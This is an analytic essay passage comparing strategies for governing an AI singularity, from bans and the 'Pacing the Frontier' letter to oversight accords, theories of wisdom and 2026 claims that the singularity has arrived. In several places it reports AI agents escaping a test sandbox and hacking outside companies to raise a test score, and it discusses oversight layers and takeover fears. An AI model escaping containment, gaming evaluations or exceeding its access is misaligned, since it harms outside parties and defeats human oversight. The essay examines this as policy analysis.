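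In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation concentrates power and fails as soon as capable models become cheap. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and want institutions to become resilient to misuse. Their plan makes sense if there is no sudden event to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors would answer that resilience comes too late if one state gets far enough ahead.

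### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

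This shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to build superintelligence. It also makes consent a condition of success, which none of the technical definitions does. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure scientific agreement or public support. Scientists can't test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build, so they would have to agree on what weaker systems show about it. Strong public support could mean a majority in one country or in most countries.

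Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar went further in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the United States has comprehensive regulations. The statement leaves open the possibility that people could eventually agree to build superintelligence, whereas the bill would require them to repeal the law first.

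### Pacing the frontier

By the summer of 2026, some of the people building these systems wanted a way to slow down. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground.

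A week later, employees of the leading companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

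The letter's approach to the prisoner's dilemma is sensible, because a company can more safely promise to slow down if it can check that others are doing so too. But the signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as intended for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defends preparing early, arguing that companies and governments can't improvise cooperation once they need it. That is a good reason to build the tools, but it doesn't establish when to use them.

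Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive said that the time had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

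1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

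Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is the part of his plan most clearly tied to its goal, and it depends on alignment research making real progress in that time. His essay leaves open how much progress would be enough.

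Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and promised similar access for evaluators at OpenAI. Musk also endorsed pacing, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about Amodei's first worry, recursive self-improvement, because it runs on the models a company uses internally, which the company could keep developing at the same speed without releasing them.

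Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, since China would be agreeing to slow down while in second place. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

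### An accord, a dialogue and a name

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
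- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Every layer concerns whether a company's systems behave as it intends, and none limits how fast the company develops them. The accord also names no common auditor or test method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves. However, the accord does say it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

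Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The two governments planned another exchange by November, but neither promised to slow down. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel, which could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

The two sides also used different names. Both agreed to "Super Intelligence", according to the American account, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. But China's statement, published the next day, refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

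On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Trump later said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory. FIRE's *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* argues that the government may choose its own officials' words, but that forcing the term on companies or the public would raise serious free-speech problems.

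The name also causes practical problems. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "superintelligence" for machines vastly better than people at nearly everything, while a federal agency that follows the order may use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts its mail. An official used to the government's term would read the call to prohibit superintelligence as a call to prohibit AI. The two countries would need to use the same threshold in a treaty, whatever they called it, and China can join a dialogue about "AI" without accepting that any threshold is near.

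### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Common Dreams describes the last as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. The government could also block models that fail independent tests. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

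The speed limit is the most specific of the five. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A minimum wait rules out a mathematical singularity, as Ord's minimum generation time does, but it needn't make progress slow. Suppose that everything except the wait takes no time, and that each round doubles capability:

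| Waiting period | Rounds in a year | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Real rounds take much longer. If building and testing a model takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens each round by about 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The 90-day wait would be a real constraint, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait is closer to a demonstration. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much better each new model can be, and companies could keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

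Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, considered the proposed waits too short and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected in principle to approving models one at a time. They think nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so a test could give a dangerous company a stamp of approval. If they are right, more time for testing won't help until the tests improve, though Amodei would say researchers need the time to improve them.

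Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can build on, and that promoting the five principles will be one of his top priorities. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

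thezvi makes a more basic complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but doesn't explain what would change its mind. thezvi would also like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. This would show how much of his objection is about China and how much is about losing the benefits of AI. On evaluators, thezvi welcomes the access that companies have given but says that it falls short of an employee's, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

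### The plans compared

Few of these plans include criteria for judging that they have failed, so most of the last column is inferred from what each plan needs to work.

| Plan | Event assumed | Speed | Actor | Main measure | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Intelligence explosion | Fairly rapid after human-level AI | Researchers and funders | Put safety research ahead of capability research | Safety research can't advance without more capable systems |
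| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated research transforms technology | A century's progress in under ten years | Governments, companies and researchers | Prepare institutions and decision tools early | AI does most research, but technology hardly speeds up |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state seeks dominance through AI | No fixed speed | Rival states | Threaten sabotage | A bid goes unnoticed, or sabotage starts a war |
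| October 2025 statement | Someone builds superintelligence | No fixed speed | Governments | Prohibit it until both conditions hold | Developers evade the ban, or nobody can assess the conditions |
| July 2026 letter | Automated AI development outpaces control | No fixed speed | US government, with others | Develop tools for slowing down | The tools can't verify a slowdown |
| Amodei | Recursive self-improvement outruns safety | Severe danger possible by 2027 | Companies, then governments | Evaluators, waiting periods and safety thresholds | The extra time brings little progress on safety |
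| White House accord | Powerful models misbehave | No fixed speed | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Audited systems still cause serious harm |
| US-China dialogue | An AI incident between countries | No fixed speed | Two governments | Report incidents and talk | A country hides an incident or misreads one |

The plans overlap most in the measures they propose. Several call for outside evaluation, and their supporters often want someone to be able to slow development down. But the same measure can serve different goals. Evaluators under Amodei's plan would verify that companies are keeping to an agreed pace, while an auditor under the accord could approve a company that was going as fast as it could, provided its controls worked.

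Some of the goals conflict. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China while they slow down. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, and a rival may struggle to tell a cautious leader from a state making such a bid. If superintelligence never arrived because the public never wanted it, supporters of a prohibition would consider that a success, but MacAskill and Moorhouse would see a loss because they hope for medical advances, abundance and better government. Trump wants to win the race, while the others are trying to make it less dangerous.

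The plans are weakest at stating the conditions they need to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors come closest to a complete strategy, because deterrence requires that rivals can detect a bid for dominance, stop it and convince others beforehand that they would. These conditions are specific enough that the RAND analysts could argue about whether they hold. Muehlhauser and Salamon also set a clear condition, that safety comes first, but gave no way to measure how far ahead it was. The October statement sets conditions without saying how to measure whether they are met, and the July letter doesn't say what would trigger action.

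The planners share a vocabulary and a few instruments, but not a concept of strategy. They could still agree on a trigger, even though they would disagree about the goal and what to do next. For example, if outside evaluators confirmed that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research, which is Anthropic's own threshold, that finding could start a waiting period under Amodei's plan. Rival states could treat it as a warning under MAIM, and supporters of a ban could take it as a sign that time was short.

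## Is there an agreed concept of wisdom for planning?

People who disagree about strategy often agree that the underlying problem is humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord attributes the present danger to the same gap.

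Sagan, Tegmark and Ord don't mean quite the same thing by wisdom. Sagan asked for consideration and foresight. Tegmark mainly wants people to prevent disasters, because learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but is a poor way to handle nuclear weapons. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who needs patience and prudence, which are traits of character as much as skills.

The comparison of growth rates is also imprecise. The most powerful bomb tested was over 2,000 times stronger in 1961 than in 1945, but there is no such figure for wisdom. It would be enough to claim that people aren't wise enough for the weapons they now own, whether or not they are getting wiser, but testing that claim would still require a definition of wisdom.

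### The common wisdom model

Psychologists have come closest to an agreed definition. In July 2019, a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle their disputes about what they were studying. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues (2020), in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, describe the result, which they call the common wisdom model. A survey of scientists who study wisdom and related subjects guided the discussion. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, moral aspirations and certain kinds of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, were the features most common across the scientists' definitions. These became the two parts of the model:

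- **Perspectival metacognition** includes knowing the limits of your knowledge, considering other viewpoints, balancing them and paying attention to context.
- **Moral aspirations** are balancing your own interests with other people's, pursuing the truth and caring about humanity as a whole.

The first part is close to the patience, flexibility and intelligence that von Neumann asked for in 1955.

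The task force illustrated the model with the example of a man who has to catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding. He can get a ticket only by stealing one from a distracted traveller who looks rich. An unwise person applies only the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one also considers loyalty to the friend. The model describes how to think about the problem, but two people could follow it carefully and still disagree about whether to take the ticket.

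The published objections mostly concern the moral part. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, find the definition of this part vague and its connection with metacognition unclear. The task force sometimes treats moral aspirations as the reason people reflect, and sometimes treats reflection as necessary for moral aspirations. If the two are independent, someone could be excellent at seeing other viewpoints and use this skill to manipulate people. Whether they are independent matters for planning, because if better reasoning brought better aims, planners could concentrate on reasoning, much as Yudkowsky at first concentrated on intelligence.

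Judith Glück, who has studied wisdom for more than twenty years, accepts both parts but thinks they describe wise reasoning in a laboratory better than they describe wise behaviour. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020), she says she could give an answer that researchers would score as wise, yet she still sometimes yells and slams doors. The model leaves out empathy and the control of emotions, although 30 experts in a 2010 survey rated their importance at 8.3 and 8.0 out of 9 on average. She suspects the task force kept only what nearly everyone agreed on.

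A later survey found the same division over morality. In the *2021 International Wisdom Summit Survey* (Grossmann, 2021), almost half of 135 scholars considered morality necessary for wisdom. Only 43 of 152 respondents knew the common model. They most often agreed with its emphasis on metacognition, but some wanted more detail about morality and others thought morality irrelevant to wisdom. Grossmann notes that the sample was not representative, so the exact shares matter less than the disagreement among specialists on such a basic question.

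*Navigating the Unknown*, a newer review by Grossmann and Weststrate, two members of the original team, puts even more weight on metacognition. Its abstract describes how people use metacognition to choose among proverbs, stories and rules of thumb. The abstract also links wisdom to cooperation and reduced polarisation but doesn't mention moral aspirations. Grossmann and Weststrate may still consider morality part of wisdom, but there is firmer agreement about how wise people reason than about what they aim for.

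Wisdom may not be a lasting trait either. *Wisdom Reconsidered*, by Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, notes that much of the field assumes it is, although researchers have hardly tested this. If wisdom varies a lot with the situation, giving whoever is in charge more time and better critics may help more than putting wise people in charge.

### Wisdom on behalf of humanity

Psychologists study how one person handles a hard problem, while writers on the long-term future have wanted a way for humanity to avoid acting on mistaken values or bad arguments.

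In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim to carry out people's **coherent extrapolated volition**, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as those wants agree. If you want a diamond and choose box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, then in a sense you wanted box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea from missing facts to limited thought and character.

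The AI would judge by predicting what the improved versions of everyone would conclude. The programmers would decide how to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the result and veto it. The main objection is that the wishes might never agree. He replied that the AI should then leave the matter alone, and that blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. These rules make the plan more cautious, but they don't determine which changes count as improvements. A devout person might become more devout with further thought, or lose their faith, depending on what they read first. The programmers would have to choose a method before the AI could predict which method people would endorse. Yudkowsky later advised against giving such a complicated aim to the first advanced AI.

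A **crucial consideration**, in Bostrom's sense, is an argument or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct our efforts, rather than merely adjust it. In one of his examples, the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread through space seems to be a reason to hurry, because each year of delay loses a vast number of lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. The same premise therefore supports caution, and by Bostrom's estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

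Planners have to make this judgement themselves, which is difficult because the next argument might reverse the conclusion again and nobody knows how many arguments are left. Bostrom's advice is to avoid hasty actions that can't be undone, invest in more analysis and build up the ability to deliberate well. That is sensible while delay does little harm, but it gives planners no way to judge when they have analysed enough.

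The **long reflection** would give humanity far more time. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make the risk of catastrophe low and keep it low, then reflect on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. MacAskill suggested in a 2018 interview that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years. Humanity as a whole would judge the options through open debate, and Ord expected ordinary life to continue during the reflection.

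Hanson argued against the long reflection in 2021 because somebody would have to stop everyone from taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, before the debate was over. He thought this would require a powerful world government, which might enforce conformity and never give up its power. Defenders can reply that this government would only need to restrict a few actions. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats a full long reflection as an ideal to approach, by keeping options open and letting societies experiment, rather than as something likely to happen. This largely avoids the need for Hanson's world government, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody takes an irreversible step before the debate ends.

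It is also unclear whether reflection would lead to agreement. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view, and also look to bargaining between people with different views. Bargaining can produce a decent outcome without making anyone wiser, but the outcome depends on who has the power to bargain.

### Wise machines

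Another possibility is to build wisdom into AI. The University of Waterloo, where Grossmann works, presented the common wisdom model as a foundation for research on wisdom in AI. He later joined a group that included Yoshua Bengio to write *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), which proposes how this might work. The paper defines wisdom by its use, which is to deal with problems that analysis can't solve, such as those where the values at stake have no common scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes.

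People manage such problems partly with rules of thumb, but the rules often conflict. For example, when a junior colleague knows more about her patient's history, a leading cardiologist could follow either "trust your judgment" or "trust knowledgeable experts". Metacognition helps her find the information she lacks, choose between the rules, and check that the result makes sense. Johnson and his co-authors would rather teach AI these ways of reasoning than give it a fixed set of correct values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be wrong. They suggest giving AI systems new, detailed dilemmas and having people grade the reasoning as well as the answer.

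The group proposed these ideas but had not built a wise machine. In a version revised in May 2025, they argue that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, so wise AI might too. This evidence is weak because those people also have human emotions and upbringings, and Lees and Young's manipulator would have the same skills. Better metacognition would also make AI more capable. A system that notices its own mistakes is a better researcher, so this work could speed up the feedback loop that worries Amodei. Johnson and his co-authors admit that building wise AI would add risk compared with halting all AI progress, but they prefer it to advancing capabilities without wisdom. They don't compare it with options in between, such as slowing down.

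In 2024, AI Impacts ran an essay competition on automating the kind of thinking that leads to what the announcement, *Essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy*, called "wise actions (whatever that means)". It attracted 90 entries. *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes unusually frank comments from the judges.

The two leading entries defined wisdom differently. Rudolf Laine, who won $7,000, argued that much of it consists of solutions stored up from past experience, including that of whole cultures. These solutions are most useful when the world changes slowly, so he expected them to matter less as AI speeds up change. Thane Ruthenis, who won $6,000, defined wisdom as rules of thumb for judging other rules of thumb, which is close to the metacognition of Johnson and his co-authors. The difference matters in planning for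 a singularity because Laine's account implies that wisdom would be scarcest just when people needed it, while the metacognitive account treats coping with unfamiliar situations as wisdom's purpose.

Chris Leong, another winner, suggested aiming for a "wisdom explosion", by analogy with Good's intelligence explosion. But a runner-up, Oscar Delaney, argued against making AI wise at all. He thought of wisdom as intuition that people have to take on trust, and wanted early AGI systems to give reasons that people can check.

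Delaney's argument impressed one of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, who concluded that wisdom might not be the right concept to focus on. He was more hopeful about tools that needn't be wise to help people reason, such as a map of the arguments in a debate. Bradford Saad, also a philosopher, had doubted that automating wisdom was a fruitful subject but ended up thinking it deserved more work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, looked for conceptual progress, sound reasoning and a connection with experiments or working systems. He thought the average essay had one or one and a half of the three.

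AI companies haven't waited for an agreed definition of wisdom. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic said it wanted the model to have good values and the practical wisdom to apply them. It also told Claude, for now, not to undermine human oversight even if its own ethical judgment favored doing so, in case its training had gone wrong. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the people overseeing the model still need wisdom.

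### Whether to wait a year

Suppose a company has finished a powerful system that could speed up medical research, and its directors must decide whether to delay the release by a year for more testing. Their staff estimate a 2% risk that the system kills everyone if they release it now and a 1.5% risk if they wait. However, a rival might release a system built with less care during that year, which would raise the risk to 3%. These figures are invented, but real directors would need similar estimates.

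Waiting lowers the total risk to 1.8% if the rival has a 20% chance of going first, but raises it to slightly above 2% if that chance is 35%. Waiting is safer only if the chance is below one-third, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

Even when waiting makes a system safer, more of the people alive today may die than if it were released sooner. Cutting the chance that it kills everyone from 2% to 1.8% saves about 17 million of them on average. More than 60 million people die every year, so if having the system a year earlier would prevent over a quarter of those deaths, release is better for people alive today. Waiting is still far better if we also count everyone who might live over the next few billion years.

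| Concept | What the directors would have to know or do | Where it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common wisdom model | Question the 20%, consult patients, critics and the rival, and set aside their own profit | How much future generations count against patients today |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Predict what everyone would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly | What to do before anyone can make that prediction, or if the wishes conflict |
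| Crucial considerations | Search for arguments that would reverse the decision, such as the rival | When to stop searching |
| Long reflection | Work out whether release is irreversible, and keep options open | What to do while a rival can act first |
| Wise AI adviser | Check the adviser's reasoning and its past record | What to do when they can't follow the reasoning |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the least useful here. The only system able to predict everyone's considered wishes might be the one the directors are deciding whether to release. Leaving the matter alone when wishes conflict doesn't help either, because the directors have to release the system or wait, and both affect everyone. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that AI should lean towards inaction when an action might do harm, but this rule has the same problem.

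The common wisdom model helps more with the procedure. Glück cites research in which people reasoned less wisely about a partner's infidelity when they imagined it happening to themselves rather than to someone else. If this also applies to company decisions, directors whose fortunes depend on the release are badly placed to judge it, and outsiders should at least review the figures. Considering other possibilities might also lead the directors to a release to only a few hospitals, which could bring some of the benefit sooner and be easier to reverse.

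Directors who did all this would probably make fewer careless mistakes. But two groups of them could still reach opposite decisions from the same figures if one gave future generations full weight and the other put living patients first. The common wisdom model requires both groups to balance the interests involved, but it has no rule for whose interests to include or how much each should count.

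## Claims in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

Since June 2025, some of the best-known people in the AI industry have said that the singularity has already begun, whereas most plans for it assume that there is still time to prepare. The claims appeared in a blog post, on a podcast and on X, Musk's social network.

### What they said

Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his blog in June 2025. The Indian Express quotes its central claim: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and he expected AI systems to produce new scientific insights by 2026 and robots to do tasks in the real world by 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the post contradicts itself and never defines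 "singularity".

Musk has made such claims for longer, since 2017 according to Marcus. In January 2026, he wrote on X that we had entered the singularity. The Week reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity". Marcus considers this claim safer because it implies that the singularity hasn't arrived yet. But Hassabis doesn't seem to have defined the singularity either, so it is hard to tell how far away he thinks it is.

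In July, Musk posted that the singularity had arrived. Live Science reports that he cited as evidence AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open mathematical problems. He didn't explain what he meant by the singularity.

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Altman went further than he had in his blog post, in an episode of the podcast Relentless. The host asked what drives the heads of technology companies. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes his answer: "We're now, like, in the singularity." He said that he and his colleagues had talked about this moment over lunch ten years earlier without taking it very seriously, and that he now expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

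ABC News, not Altman, defines the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself and progress may become difficult to control. Altman said that AI had followed an exponential curve without any single tipping point, so it is unclear what had begun by July 2026 that hadn't begun earlier.

Musk made his most recent claim on 22 November, in reply to Liv Boeree, a science presenter and former poker champion. She had joked that a nineteenth-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes his reply: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't name the model or give specific evidence. He seems to equate the singularity with the arrival of superintelligence, one of the nine meanings Sandberg found. None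 of the other claims comes as close to a definition.

### The Riemann proof

Boeree's joke was about the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians have formulas that estimate how many there are below any limit. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the example of the 78,498 primes below a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss's method estimates 78,627, which is 129 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero:

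ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number. The sum converges only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is a standard way to extend the function to other values. The extended function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann supposed that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that if he was right, the primes stray from the estimate as little as possible. By 2021 mathematicians had used computers to check trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

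On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his own description of some parts "might make zero sense".

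He released the proof itself only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Hindustan Times expected the checks to take weeks. They took a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after volunteers had established four things:

- The code uses the right statement of the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
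- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The theorem that Alpöge proved is the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed this.
- Every step is valid. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the view of James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, that the proof is correct, as far as anyone can tell, but that nobody fully understands it. The article adds that no journal had published a complete human-readable account by early December. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, but the joint statement covers only the original.

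The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether he qualifies. Its president, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute is therefore unlikely to award the prize before December 2028, even if it decides he qualifies.

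The proof is much better evidence than most of what AI companies report about their own models, because outsiders can run the check themselves. They don't have to trust Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in good publicity because it floated on the Nasdaq that week. Claude's share of the work is less certain, since it depends on Alpöge's account. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach, so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

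It also bears on Vinge's story of the prisoner whose slow-thinking masters can't fully check its advice. Mathematicians can now rely on a result they don't understand, because much simpler programs have checked it. But that is a special feature of mathematics, since no program can certify that a drug is safe or that a treaty will hold.

### The replies

Marcus tested the claims made in July, before the Riemann proof, against several definitions. There was no age of abundance, and employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. People hadn't merged with machines, and he didn't think they had lost the ability to foresee the future. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. According to Live Science, these include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs without inventing any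 cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, AI could do at most two.

The Riemann proof might raise that count, depending on how much human help the bet allows. It wouldn't change his answer, because Good's machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

Marcus is less convincing about control. He says we can still shut AI off if we want to, and that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a test that a person at OpenAI launched without the usual safeguards. But OpenAI's technical report in August showed that the company took about a week to find out that its agents were probably responsible, and people can't stop an attack they haven't noticed. He also says that mainly greed keeps people from shutting AI off, which, if true, means that those who could do it have strong reasons not to.

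The attack is nevertheless poor evidence that the singularity has begun, because an AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to get through a badly built barrier. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the attack showed incompetence, since engineers routinely isolate risky software and OpenAI had failed to do it properly.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also blame OpenAI's security. They hold that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which today's models don't satisfy. According to The Week, they add that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good reason to distrust sentences such as "AI is now smarter than people". But if there is no common scale, no one can determine whether machines are more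 intelligent than people, so Riemer and Peter couldn't say that AI had failed to meet a definition that requires this. Good's definition avoids the problem because it requires a machine to beat everyone at every intellectual task, which can be judged without a common scale.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI becoming conscious as speculative and "made up". None of the main definitions of the singularity requires consciousness, and Good's intelligence explosion could happen without it. Huang sells chips to AI companies and Altman runs one, so both have a stake in the question.

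Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk's post of 22 November that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users replied that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

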